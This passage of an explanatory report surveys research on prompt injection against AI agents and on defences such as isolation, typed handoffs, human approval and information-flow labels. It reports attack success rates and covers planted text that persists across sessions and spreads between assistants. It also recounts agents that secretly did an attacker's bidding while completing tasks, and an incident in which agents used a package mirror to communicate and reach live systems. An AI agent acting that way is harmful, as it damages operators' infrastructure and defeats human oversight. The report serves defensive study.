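*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the deployment agent's. Models received a network problem together with a ticket, log, chat message or runbook excerpt, and the researchers recorded which tool each model chose first. One of the tools changed the network's configuration. Some of the planted texts were blunt orders, while others were fake approvals or fake runbook updates.

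The models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. A safety warning in the prompt reduced this to about 26%. When software checked each proposed change against genuine approval records before carrying it out, no unsafe action got through. But the three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a company would probably give a stronger model access to its live network. The experiment also tested only the models' actions.

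Better evidence on stronger models comes from coding agents, which read a project's documentation to learn how to install it. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) altered only the setup files of small software projects and asked agents to set the projects up. They tested nine combinations of agent program and model, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

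The results depended heavily on what was wrong with the instructions:

- **A misspelled package name:** the agents nearly always noticed an obvious misspelling. (A package is a ready-made software component.)
- **An untrusted outside server as the source:** three combinations refused in all ten runs, and the other six installed the package in all ten.
- **A version with a published security flaw:** all nine combinations installed it in every one of 270 runs.
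- **An error message recommending an unrelated package:** every combination refused in every run.

Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents are suspicious of instructions in a program's output but not of those in a project's own files. This is a problem for runbooks, which agents have good reason to trust. Their finding also seems to conflict with LogJack, where several models followed commands in logs. One difference is that Bagmar and Saraf's agents could compare the error message with the project's files, which didn't mention the package.

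The same model can also behave differently depending on which coding tool runs it. Opus 4.8 avoided a suspicious package server on the same computer in 10 of 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 refused the outside server every time in Copilot CLI but never in Claude Code.

The agents often had the knowledge they needed to spot a problem but did not check for one. Sonnet 4.6 refused one flawed version in 2 of 10 runs, but in all 10 when the prompt told it to check versions for known flaws. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trusted a project introduction's description of an installer and ran the installer without opening it.

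How often an attack works also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured how often coding agents fell for harmful content planted in project files. GPT-5.5 in Codex did so in 45% of runs when asked to run the tests, 25% when asked to prepare the project, and 15% when asked to fix a bug. For Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the corresponding figures were 12.5%, 5.6% and 2.6%. *Trojan Horse* (October 2026) extends this kind of test to GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

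These are the most direct tests of whether documentation can steer an agent that takes actions. But the researchers planted the text themselves, so the tests don't cover entry or handoff. The agents were also setting up or working on software projects, not changing a company's live servers.

### Surviving a handoff

Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, tested handoff and action together. An agent completed one task and saved its results in a file or database. A fresh session, with no memory of the first, then used those results for a second task. The attacker had tampered with the skills (instruction packages) that the agent used in both sessions. They ran 270 attack cases on each of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 1,890 runs in total.

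In 50.2% of the runs, the saved content led to the intended harm in the second session. The rate ranged from 35.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 61.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex. False facts led to harm more often than planted instructions, at 61.0% against 49.5%. In one of the false-fact attacks, the agent recorded a software problem as resolved in the first session because a workaround existed, then told customers in the second session that the company had fixed it. A company might not notice such harm, because in 53% of all runs the agent finished the user's work and also did what the attacker wanted.

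The attacker had an unusual advantage because the second skill told the agent to rely on the planted content. An honest deployment agent has no such skill, but a company that tells its agent to follow the runbook is giving it a fairly similar instruction.

Text can also survive several handoffs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each have a private assistant and exchange ordinary files. The assistants can't contact each other, but one may remember planted text from a file and copy it into the next file it writes. The researchers ran each of 36 simulated groups twice per model and measured how many successive assistants the text reached:

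| Model | At least one | At least two | At least three | At least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

An outside service run by the attacker restored the planted text to its original wording at each step, so these figures are higher than they would be if the assistants had to preserve the wording themselves. An attack counted as successful if the next assistant stored the attacker's goal in its memory, even if it took no harmful action.

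Without that kind of help, planted instructions tend to weaken. In *AgentWorm* (2026), text that began as an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague as successive agents rewrote it. Each further step on that route succeeded 74% of the time.

By contrast, the customer's guess in the running example gained authority each time an agent rewrote it. This may be because summaries weaken the forceful wording that an order depends on, but also drop the caveats that mark a claim as doubtful. If so, planted orders are less likely to survive handoffs than plausible mistakes. Liao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but their experiment measured only one handoff and wasn't designed to test it.

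### An attack on six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a team of agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to five others, which retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, first with only safety instructions in the prompts and then with four defences. The defences were signing messages between agents, filtering what entered and left each agent, limiting each agent's tools to its role, and watching for unusual communication.

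| Type of attack | Safety prompts only | With role-limited tools added | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| In the results of tool calls | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| In messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| On the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% after the defences were added. The drop is large either way, but the 4.2% figure doesn't match their own results by type of attack. Weighting each type by its number of attacks gives about 31% before the defences, as reported, but about 3.2% after them.

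Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest rate among the three for each attack. The 31.2% baseline therefore may not be the failure rate of any single version of the system. They also found that 67% of agents were vulnerable, which means four out of six.

They also state that limiting each agent's tools eliminated privilege escalation entirely, but they counted only direct calls by an agent to a tool outside its role. The running example already limits tools this way. These limits don't stop one agent from steering another that holds the tool. In the table, attacks through messages between agents succeeded exactly as often with role-limited tools alone as before.

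Signing did the most against those attacks, reducing them from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain that an attacker can't forge a signature by planting instructions. But a signed message can still be false, and the documentation agent would have legitimately signed its runbook page.

The attacks through tool results start at the entry link, while those through messages between agents start after an attacker has compromised the sender. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the whole chain succeeds.

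### Multiplying the links

Nobody seems to have published a test of the complete path, in which a documentation agent's writing leads a deployment agent to change live infrastructure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists planted instructions, lossy summaries and the loss of source information among failures that no single benchmark has yet tested as one chain.

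It's tempting to fill the gap by multiplying the rates for the separate links. Suppose that entry succeeds 40% of the time, handoff 50% and action 60%. (These figures and the others in this calculation are invented.) If the links are independent, the whole chain succeeds in

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12

or 12% of attempts. But the links may not be independent. The exact formula is

P(chain) = P(entry) × P(handoff, given entry) × P(action, given entry and handoff)

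so the last two rates have to come from texts that have already passed the earlier links. A plausible text is likely to do well at every link and a crude one badly. Suppose half of the texts are plausible and half are crude:

| Texts (invented figures) | Entry | Handoff | Action | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible half | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Crude half | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
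| Average | 40% | 50% | 60% | 25.5% |

Testing each link separately on all of the texts would give the same 40%, 50% and 60% as before, but the chain succeeds more than twice as often. Using the same model for every agent could have a similar effect, because a claim that fools the first agent may well fool the others.

Dependence between steps can also lower the chain's overall success rate. The orders forceful enough to make the last agent act might be the ones a filter catches at entry. With these three averages, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

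Published rates are even harder to combine because some already cover two links. Pasquini and colleagues' 90% covers entry and action, and Liao and colleagues' 50.2% covers handoff and action. Multiplying them would count action twice and mix results from different models and tasks.

Repeated attempts raise the total. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

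1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. Sending the same text again may help less, since GPT-4o gave the same result five times out of five on some of Shah's texts. An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better. In *AgentXploit* (2026), fixed attack texts succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 41.5% of cases, while an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 50 times reached 79.2%. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its search against Grok 4.6 was stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, and the paper warns that this doesn't show that Grok is immune.

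A runbook also gives one successful handoff several chances to cause harm. If the deployment agent follows the bad line in 60% of alarms, independently each time, it has an 84% chance of following it at least once in two alarms. The chain's overall success rate then rises from 12% to 16.8%. With more alarms, it approaches 20%, which is the chance that entry and handoff both succeed.

Every ticket is also another chance for an honest mistake. If only one ticket in 1,000 led to a wrong change, a company that received 1,000 tickets a month would have a 63% chance of at least one such change each month.

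## What should be kept apart, and what may still pass between agents?

A wrong claim can pass through any channel between two agents, so a company can lower the risk by removing the channels it doesn't need. It can separate the agents' credentials, context windows, stored data, instruction files and the environments where their tools run. But agents that work together have to exchange something, so the company must also decide what they may share and who checks it.

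### Credentials

If all the agents in the running example shared a role as broad as AgentCore's old default, the documentation agent could directly give the deployment agent a task or edit its memory. Separate credentials prevent both, but they don't remove any of the five arrows in the example, because those arrows carry text and each agent already has its own credentials.

GitHub goes further in Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside a software project's automated workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an automated workflow normally shares the same access, so an agent that can run commands could find keys in configuration files or logs. In Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in its own container (a sealed-off environment on the machine), and other containers hold the keys. For example, when the agent calls its language model, the request goes through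 a proxy that has the key. Because the agent never has the keys, it can't leak them, but it can still write misleading text.

### Context windows

A group chat among four agents has 12 arrows because each agent writes to the other three. The running example has only five because each agent reads only certain documents. This restriction protects the other agents from the deployment agent's influence, but it doesn't protect the infrastructure, which the support, documentation and test agents can all still reach.

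*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) more strictly separates the apps that an assistant uses from outside developers. Each app runs in its own "spoke", with its own language model. A central "hub" receives the user's request, plans the steps and gives each app the context it needs. Apps can't contact each other directly, so their requests go through the hub and need the user's permission. The design also prevents accidental leaks. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that keeps everything in one context might give a travel app personal data it had collected for a symptom checker.

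This design works well against text planted in tool results. When Ji and colleagues ran a standard set of such attacks, 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT. However, the hub also uses a language model, and *ACE* (2025) points out that each app's output goes into that model's prompt before it chooses the next step. IsolateGPT therefore removes the direct paths between apps but leaves an indirect one through the hub. Ji and colleagues also found that when the hub itself searched a database containing planted text, 43 to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm, compared with 3 to 6% when a spoke read the text.

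How much this isolation costs is disputed. Wu and colleagues report no loss of functionality, and less than 30% extra running time for three-quarters of their test queries. Ji and colleagues report a drop in task success of up to 34% and a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. Their detailed results for tasks that needed two tools are as follows:

| System | Correct tool calls | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Average time |
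|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 79.3% | Not applicable | 10.4 s |
| IsolateGPT | 37.3% | 18.3% | 34.1 s |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues' own system) | 71.3% | 0% | 11.2 s |

The 34% figure matches the gap between IsolateGPT and SEAgent. IsolateGPT scored 42 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent. With a single tool, it scored only 16 points lower, but its running time still doubled.

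Ji and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and to make the comparison they had to rewrite conversations as single requests, which may have put IsolateGPT at a disadvantage. But their 214 tasks and 52 tools were more varied than those in Wu and colleagues' tests. It makes sense that isolation causes the most trouble on tasks where apps have to cooperate, because an isolating system can misclassify legitimate cooperation as an attack.

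A milder form of separation has smaller drawbacks. SEAgent clears each agent's context after every round and restores only the earlier entries that seem relevant from that agent's own separate memory. In tests with teams of five and nine agents, users had to send 11 to 17% more messages, but the teams achieved their goals at least as often.

### Memories and caches

Giving each domain its own store removes connections that don't appear in any list of permissions, such as the build cache that linked Cline's triage agent to its release workflow. A company can also make a store read-only for the agents that use it. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system for teams of agents in which an organisation's document library is read-only, so the agents can learn from it but can't leave notes in it for one another.

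The separation between Apodex's own agents depends on how a company sets up the system. One setting gives each agent a private copy of the workspace, which the coordinator can inspect but the other agents can't. Another has all the agents share one workspace and keep to different folders "by convention". The convention prevents accidental overwriting, but it won't stop a misled agent that has permission to write anywhere in the workspace.

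The running example has no shared memory or cache, so separating stores would not remove any of its five arrows, but it would prevent someone from accidentally adding a sixth.

### Instruction files

The company can allow only engineers to change AGENTS.md, similar instruction files and the skills that agents load. The documentation agent's text then has only the low authority of tool output, but the deployment agent still reads it and may treat it as true.

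GitHub's *Security Architecture* suggests optionally asking a second model to look for changes to workflow files and other security-sensitive files. This is a weaker safeguard than a server that refuses every such write, because the model may miss a change.

Files that the rules refer to need the same protection. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied software that organisations use to exchange trade documents, in which a written policy uses each field's sensitivity label to determine who may see it. They made six edits that changed only a field's label. All six changed which requests the system allowed, but a check that compared only the policy's text detected none of them. Similarly, if the deployment agent may switch off any firewall rule marked "temporary", whoever marks the rules controls which ones the agent may switch off.

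### The environment in which tools run

An agent's tools can use whatever is available where they run, including other programs' files and network connections. GitHub's container makes most of the machine read-only and limits network access to approved addresses. This removes unplanned routes, such as a file left in a shared folder. It doesn't affect the text that the agent is supposed to produce, and Goel notes that sandboxing alone can't prevent prompt injection.

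Agents can turn even an approved address into a channel between them. Lee and Lee describe an incident from July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment without direct internet access, but they could use a mirror, a server that supplies copies of software packages. They used the mirror to communicate with each other, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it and in another company's systems to reach that company's live infrastructure.

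A tighter environment also takes more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. GitHub found that many coding agents stop working in a simple container, so it gives some of them read-only access to programs on the host machine.

### Typed handoffs

With all five separations in place, the deployment agent could still read the runbook and the test report. The company can limit what passes through such a connection by using a typed handoff, which replaces free text with fields that each accept only a fixed set of values.

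*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, which wrongly assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. A form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have left the booking agent less to guess.

Suppose the company replaces the test agent's report with two fields: which of eight approved versions of the upload service it tested, and whether the test passed. There are 8 × 2 = 16 possible messages. A choice among N messages carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so this handoff carries at most

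log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

By comparison, a page of free text might have 3,000 characters. Even if the agent could use only 32 different characters, each would carry up to 5 bits, for a total of up to 15,000 bits per page. Most of the possible pages would be gibberish, but a small fraction of them is enough to include one with a false diagnosis and a harmful command.

Four bits are too few for a new command, but one bit can cause harm. If the approved list contains two versions and one has a known security flaw, a single bit is enough to choose the flawed one. The receiving agent may not object, since Bagmar and Saraf's coding agents readily installed versions with published flaws. In the running example, one bit also determines whether the firewall rule is on or off.

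A typed handoff limits how much the sender can specify, but not how bad the worst option is. Its main advantage is that engineers can check what would happen if an attacker chose each of the 16 messages, which they couldn't do for every possible page of text. They also have to keep the list current, because a version that was safe in March may have a published flaw by July.

Software has to enforce the allowed values. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested six ways of prompting a model not to leak restricted information in a handoff, two of which specified a structured format. Across all six, information leaked in 58 of 288 tests with GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Both structured formats leaked under some conditions. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), apparently discussing the same research, adds that a typed format didn't reliably do better than free text. One possible reason is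 that a typed field can still accept whole paragraphs. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, for example, the body of a new issue is a structured field, but it can hold between 20 and 65,000 characters, which is plenty of room for a misleading runbook.

Good fields can be hard to choose. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) reports that finding a suitable format for a bug-fixing agent took considerable testing. It also acknowledges that an attacker could still mislead the receiving agent with values the format allows.

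A typed handoff can lose caveats just as a summary can. A test agent that noticed it had uploaded only a small file would have no field for reporting that. The company could add a field for "small" or "large", raising the limit to five bits, but only if somebody had thought of file size beforehand.

### Proposing and publishing

Some work can't fit into a few fields because the agent has to write sentences, as a documentation agent does. For that work, the company can instead separate writing a text from putting it into use.

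GitHub's Agentic Workflows divide a change into steps:

1. The agent runs with read-only access and records the changes it wants, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the project's files).
2. A second model, in a separate job without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
3. Fixed filters limit the kinds and number of changes, and can remove links.
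4. Separate jobs carry out the remaining changes, each with permission for only its own kind of change.

Before any agent starts, a compiler also sets out what each stage may do, what data that stage produces and which later stages may use that data.

This design prevents the agent from changing the project directly, but GitHub acknowledges that a compromised component can still influence what it passes to the next stage. A runbook line about switching off a firewall rule would probably get through the filters, because it contains no secret, link or malicious code. The second model might not flag it either, since by default it uses the same AI engine as the first. Teams can also set GitHub to publish or merge some changes without human review.

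Apodex similarly separates producing a file from publishing it. Agents prepare drafts in the workspace, but only one at a time may publish. That agent must declare which files it will deliver, and the software blocks it from writing any others to the output folder. At the end, the software compares the results with an earlier snapshot, so an old file with the right name doesn't count as a delivery.

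These rules are mainly meant to make long projects reliable, and Apodex doesn't claim that they make the content correct. They also have gaps, since all agents can write to a shared scratch folder and the guard covers only Apodex's own file and command tools, not every write on the system. In the running example, rules like these would keep an unfinished draft away from the deployment agent but wouldn't stop the documentation agent from publishing a finished page that was wrong.

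Lee and Lee let agents draft policies but not publish them. The publishing service accepts only drafts that a person has approved. Each approval expires quickly, works once and applies to one exact draft. No agent can contact the service that issues approvals. Lee and Lee conclude that no sequence of agent actions can change the published rules without a person's approval.

Lee and Lee acknowledge that a person may still approve a bad draft. They constructed 90 edits to test the system, 75 of which would have changed what it allowed or required if published. They then tested a program that compares each draft with the current policy and flags risky changes for closer review. Under a narrow reading of its rules, the program missed 33 of the 69 effective edits to the policy's text. Under a broad reading it missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. Because the edits were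 constructed for the test, these figures don't show how often agents would propose such changes. Lee and Lee also didn't test whether people would reject the flagged edits.

### Approval by a fixed check

Endorsement is a deliberate decision, by a person or a fixed check, to treat untrusted content as trusted for a stated use. A fixed check is an ordinary program whose rules don't depend on what any agent wrote.

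For example, before anyone switches off the upload rule, a program could check how many uploads the firewall had blocked under that rule in the past ten minutes. If it blocked none, switching the rule off won't help. The people responsible for the infrastructure should write this program. Unlike the test agent's trial with a small file, it would check the live servers.

The change must also stay the same after approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend tying each approval to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact change, and confirming just before release that the change is still the one approved. If an engineer approves a change to one server and the agent then adds a second server, the digest no longer matches and the software refuses the change.

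A fixed check tests only the condition it was written to test. Suppose the rule really had blocked some uploads because they contained malware. The program would correctly report that the rule was blocking uploads, but somebody would still have to decide whether to switch the rule off.

### Approval by a person

A reviewer needs to see the proposed change and the sources behind it, not only the deployment agent's explanation. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a restriction survives when one agent describes it to another. The restriction survived in all 120 cases when it was passed on directly. It was lost in 28.3% of cases when the handoff put a deadline first or left an unresolved approval to the next agent.

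AWS advises companies to show reviewers the proposed action, the relevant data sources, the possible consequences and the agent's reasoning, so that they don't have to search through raw logs. The reasoning is probably best shown last, because an agent that has read a wrong runbook will give plausible reasons for the wrong repair. For a runbook change, the most useful view would be the old and new lines side by side, with a link to the customer's ticket.

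Good information doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

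Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The dangerous commands were also easy to recognise, whereas switching off a firewall rule can look like a routine repair. The classifier might therefore do much worse on the running example. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

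Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, expects a similar decline in people who repeatedly approve agents' actions, from a good job at first to an okay job and soon a poor one (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree adds that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agents that human approvals slow down.

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Lee and Lee propose a limit on how many risky changes one person may review in a given period. The rest wait in a visible queue, so managers can see when reviewers are overloaded. In their simulations with a central review team, this required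 one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how many drafts each organisation submitted.

### The running example, redrawn

The company could combine these measures as follows:

| Agent | Reads | Writes | What else it may do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Public tickets, general documentation | Ticket summaries with links to the tickets | Nothing |
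| Documentation agent | Ticket summaries | General documentation, proposed runbook changes | Nothing |
| Test agent | General documentation, proposed runbook changes | The two-field test result | Run tests in a separate test environment |
| Deployment agent | Alarms with fixed fields, live measurements, the approved runbook | Requests for firewall changes | Restart services and free disk space |

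An engineer reviews each proposed runbook change next to the original ticket. A fixed program reads the test result and installs the chosen version if the test passed. The deployment agent never sees that result, because a language model might respond to it with any action it can take. Firewall changes need both the program's check and an engineer's approval.

Reach now looks like this, if it includes only what can happen without a person's approval:

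| Agent | Reach before | Reach now |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Everything that any of the four may do | Writing summaries and general documentation, proposing runbook changes, running and reporting tests, installing one of eight approved versions |
| Documentation agent | Everything that any of the four may do | The same as the support agent |
| Test agent | Running tests, writing reports, changing live infrastructure | Running and reporting tests, installing one of eight approved versions |
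| Deployment agent | Changing live infrastructure | Restarting services, freeing disk space, requesting firewall changes |

The firewall is now outside every agent's reach. A customer's ticket could still affect which approved version runs, so the list of eight has to be good. If reach also included what agents can bring about by persuading an engineer, which Lee and Lee leave open, the support and documentation agents could influence the firewall again.

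The customer's guess would now get as far as a proposed runbook change. The engineer would see the words "I think" in the ticket and might reject the change. If the engineer approved it anyway, the deployment agent would request the firewall change three weeks later. The fixed check would then reject the request because the rule hadn't blocked any uploads.

This protection makes the system less useful. Good advice from customers takes longer to reach the runbook, and an engineer has to read every proposal. If incidents came as often as in D'Antonio and Xie's system at AWS, one proposal per incident would mean about 14 reviews a week. The test agent can't report anything unexpected to the program that installs new versions. Because visitors can plant text in error logs, the deployment agent no longer reads them and will miss some causes they would have revealed. It also can't try a repair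 that the engineers haven't approved, so if the firewall rule really does start blocking uploads at 3:47 a.m., customers will have to wait until somebody wakes an engineer.

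## Can a system track where text came from and block unsafe actions?

In the redrawn company, an engineer can recognize the customer's guess because the support agent links each summary to its ticket, but this works only if the agent includes the right link. Software outside the model can track sources more reliably by labeling each piece of text, copying the label to whatever an agent writes after reading that text, and blocking dangerous actions that depend on text with the wrong label. This is called information-flow control, and it is decades older than language models.

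### Labels and Biba's rule

Confidentiality labels record who may read a text, and integrity labels record how much a system should trust it. The integrity label is the one that matters in the running example. In the simplest scheme, it is either trusted or untrusted.

In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed a strict rule for integrity: nothing may read information that is less trustworthy than itself. As *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out, this rules out any task that depends on untrusted data. A trusted deployment agent couldn't even open a runbook that the documentation agent had written from a ticket. A looser version of the rule allows the reading but gives the output the lowest trust level among its inputs:

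label(output) = min(label(input₁), label(input₂), …)

Here, untrusted text ranks below trusted text, and rewriting a text doesn't change its label. For example, in the system that *SPA* (2026) describes, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

In the original version of the running example, the labels would look like this:

| Text or action | What went into it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | A customer's guess | Untrusted |
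| Ticket summary | The ticket | Untrusted |
| New line in the runbook | The summary | Untrusted |
| Test report | The runbook | Untrusted |
| Request to switch off the firewall rule | The alarm, the runbook and the test report | Untrusted |

The system also needs a policy for acting on the labels. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a common one, under which an agent may act only if everything that influenced its decision came from trusted sources. The software would therefore not switch off the rule even if the ticket was true, and the policy would block an honest guess as reliably as a planted instruction.

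Such a system would still not stop two of the problems described earlier. A restart command that an engineer approved in March is still labeled trusted in July, when it shuts down the wrong machine. If the documentation agent goes beyond its assigned role using only trusted sources, the page it writes is also labeled trusted.

A more detailed label helps with the overstepping. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have contributed to a text. When an agent combines two texts, the software merges the lists:

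{customer, support agent} ∪ {documentation agent} = {customer, support agent, documentation agent}

The company could then require that firewall changes depend only on text from its infrastructure engineers. A runbook line written by the documentation agent would fail that requirement even if no customer had influenced it.

### Why almost everything becomes untrusted

The same policy would stop the deployment agent from doing its job, because once the agent had read the untrusted runbook, the software would block it from restarting a service or freeing disk space. The documentation agent reads ticket summaries all day, so every page it edits would soon be untrusted, along with everything other agents write after reading those pages.

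A rough calculation with invented figures shows how quickly agents' outputs can lose their trusted status. Suppose 1% of source texts are untrusted, and an agent reads 20 texts before writing a page. If the sources are independent, the page stays trusted with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If another agent reads 20 such pages, its output stays trusted with probability 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

*Trident* (2026) calls this problem label creep. It is hard to avoid because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context window influenced a model's answer. *Kairos* (2026) describes tracking individual values through a model as an open problem, so systems usually label an answer according to everything in the context window.

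Finer labels slow the spread of untrusted labels. Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of its result separately, so a ticket's date, which the ticketing system sets, could stay trusted even though the customer's words are not. They also mention a method of identifying which messages influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, which can justify a higher label. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, because a single untrusted item otherwise lowers the label of the whole summary.

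Eventually, though, the company has to let some untrusted text through, which requires endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as an established kind of exception, since agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation. In the redrawn company, the engineer endorses a runbook line by approving it, which changes the line's label but not its content. If the engineer approves a false claim, every later check will treat it as trusted, so the engineer's decision becomes an attacker's best target.

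A system can at least limit what one endorsement does. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system in which a user's confirmation creates a new, trusted copy of a value for use with one tool, while the original stays untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language in which endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to that step. A documentation agent that had just read a ticket therefore couldn't mark its own page as trusted, even if it could call the endorsement function.

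### SEAgent

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, applies rules of this kind to teams of agents. It works in five steps:

1. Before the system runs, developers label every agent, tool and database. An agent is either trusted or "unfiltered", which means that nobody has verified it. Databases have the same two trust labels and a privacy label. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how trustworthy and how private its results are.
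2. When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph. It adds an arrow each time information passes between the user, an agent, a tool or a database.
3. Developers write policies, each of which has a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path through the graph and a rule about the labels along that path.
4. Before a tool runs, the decision engine compares the graph with the policies, starting with the most specific. The first match decides. If nothing matches, the tool runs.
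5. After each request, SEAgent erases the graph along with the agents' context windows. When it restores relevant entries from its log of earlier requests and results, it also adds arrows from their sources to the new graph. A language model selects the entries but can't rewrite them, so caveats don't disappear as they do in summaries.

A policy for the running example could look like this:

```
Goal: ask
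Path: db:$D -> agent:$A -> tool:change_firewall
Rule: D.integrity == "UNFILTERED"
```

D stands for any database and A for any agent. If an agent has read from an unverified database and then tries to change the firewall, SEAgent shows an engineer the path from the database to the firewall and asks what to do. The documentation would count as unverified because an agent writes it, so SEAgent would have interrupted the mistaken firewall change.

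In SEAgent, a database's label covers everything in it and can't change while the system is running. SEAgent would therefore treat an approved runbook and an unreviewed draft in the same database the same way, so the company would have to store them in separate databases.

The engineer can also answer "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception for any text that takes that path, not just the current text. If the documentation agent wrote another wrong line a month later, that line could reach the firewall without anyone being asked to approve it.

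None of the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested would have stopped the running example if the runbook were an ordinary file on the company's own computers. Their main policy on tool results covers only data from outside services, another covers only databases, and their policy on agents covers only unverified agents. They present these policies as a baseline for others to extend.

### What the tests of SEAgent measured

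SEAgent blocked every attack in the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. An unprotected agent fell for between 7% and 80% of the InjecAgent attacks, depending on the category. SEAgent's policies forbid the paths these attacks take, either from unverified text to a sensitive tool or from private data to an outgoing email, so the perfect score is not very surprising. The attacks fail as long as the labels are right.

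The protection depends heavily on the labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. On InjecAgent's 80 tools, the model and the people agreed closely overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 means perfect agreement). They agreed less about how sensitive each tool was, with a kappa of 0.77. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, but people rated it moderate because it could take a user to a phishing site.

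Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for unverified agents or confused deputies, the attacks most like the running example. They tested only the smart lock scenario described earlier, in which SEAgent kept the door locked.

SEAgent's only false alarms on harmless tasks came when a task needed three or more tools. There were two, a rate of about 5%. Both times, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues propose labeling Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, text planted there could then lead the agent to take actions the policy is meant to block.

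In longer conversations, teams with SEAgent also used fewer tokens than agents that kept their whole history: 32% fewer for travel planning and 39% fewer for arranging mortgages. A language model simulated the tools in this benchmark, so Ji and colleagues left out the labels and policies. The savings therefore come from the memory, and the benchmark didn't measure how often the policies would block legitimate cooperation between agents. On short tasks with a single agent, the memory increased token use by about a third, and the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68%.

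### Does SEAgent's label survive in a saved file?

SEAgent keeps its graph for only one request, but the running example spans three weeks. When the documentation agent writes the runbook line, the graph links the ticket summary to the agent and the agent to the tool that saves the page. SEAgent erases this graph when the request ends. When the alarm goes off, SEAgent starts a new graph and records the page as the output of a database or file-reading tool.

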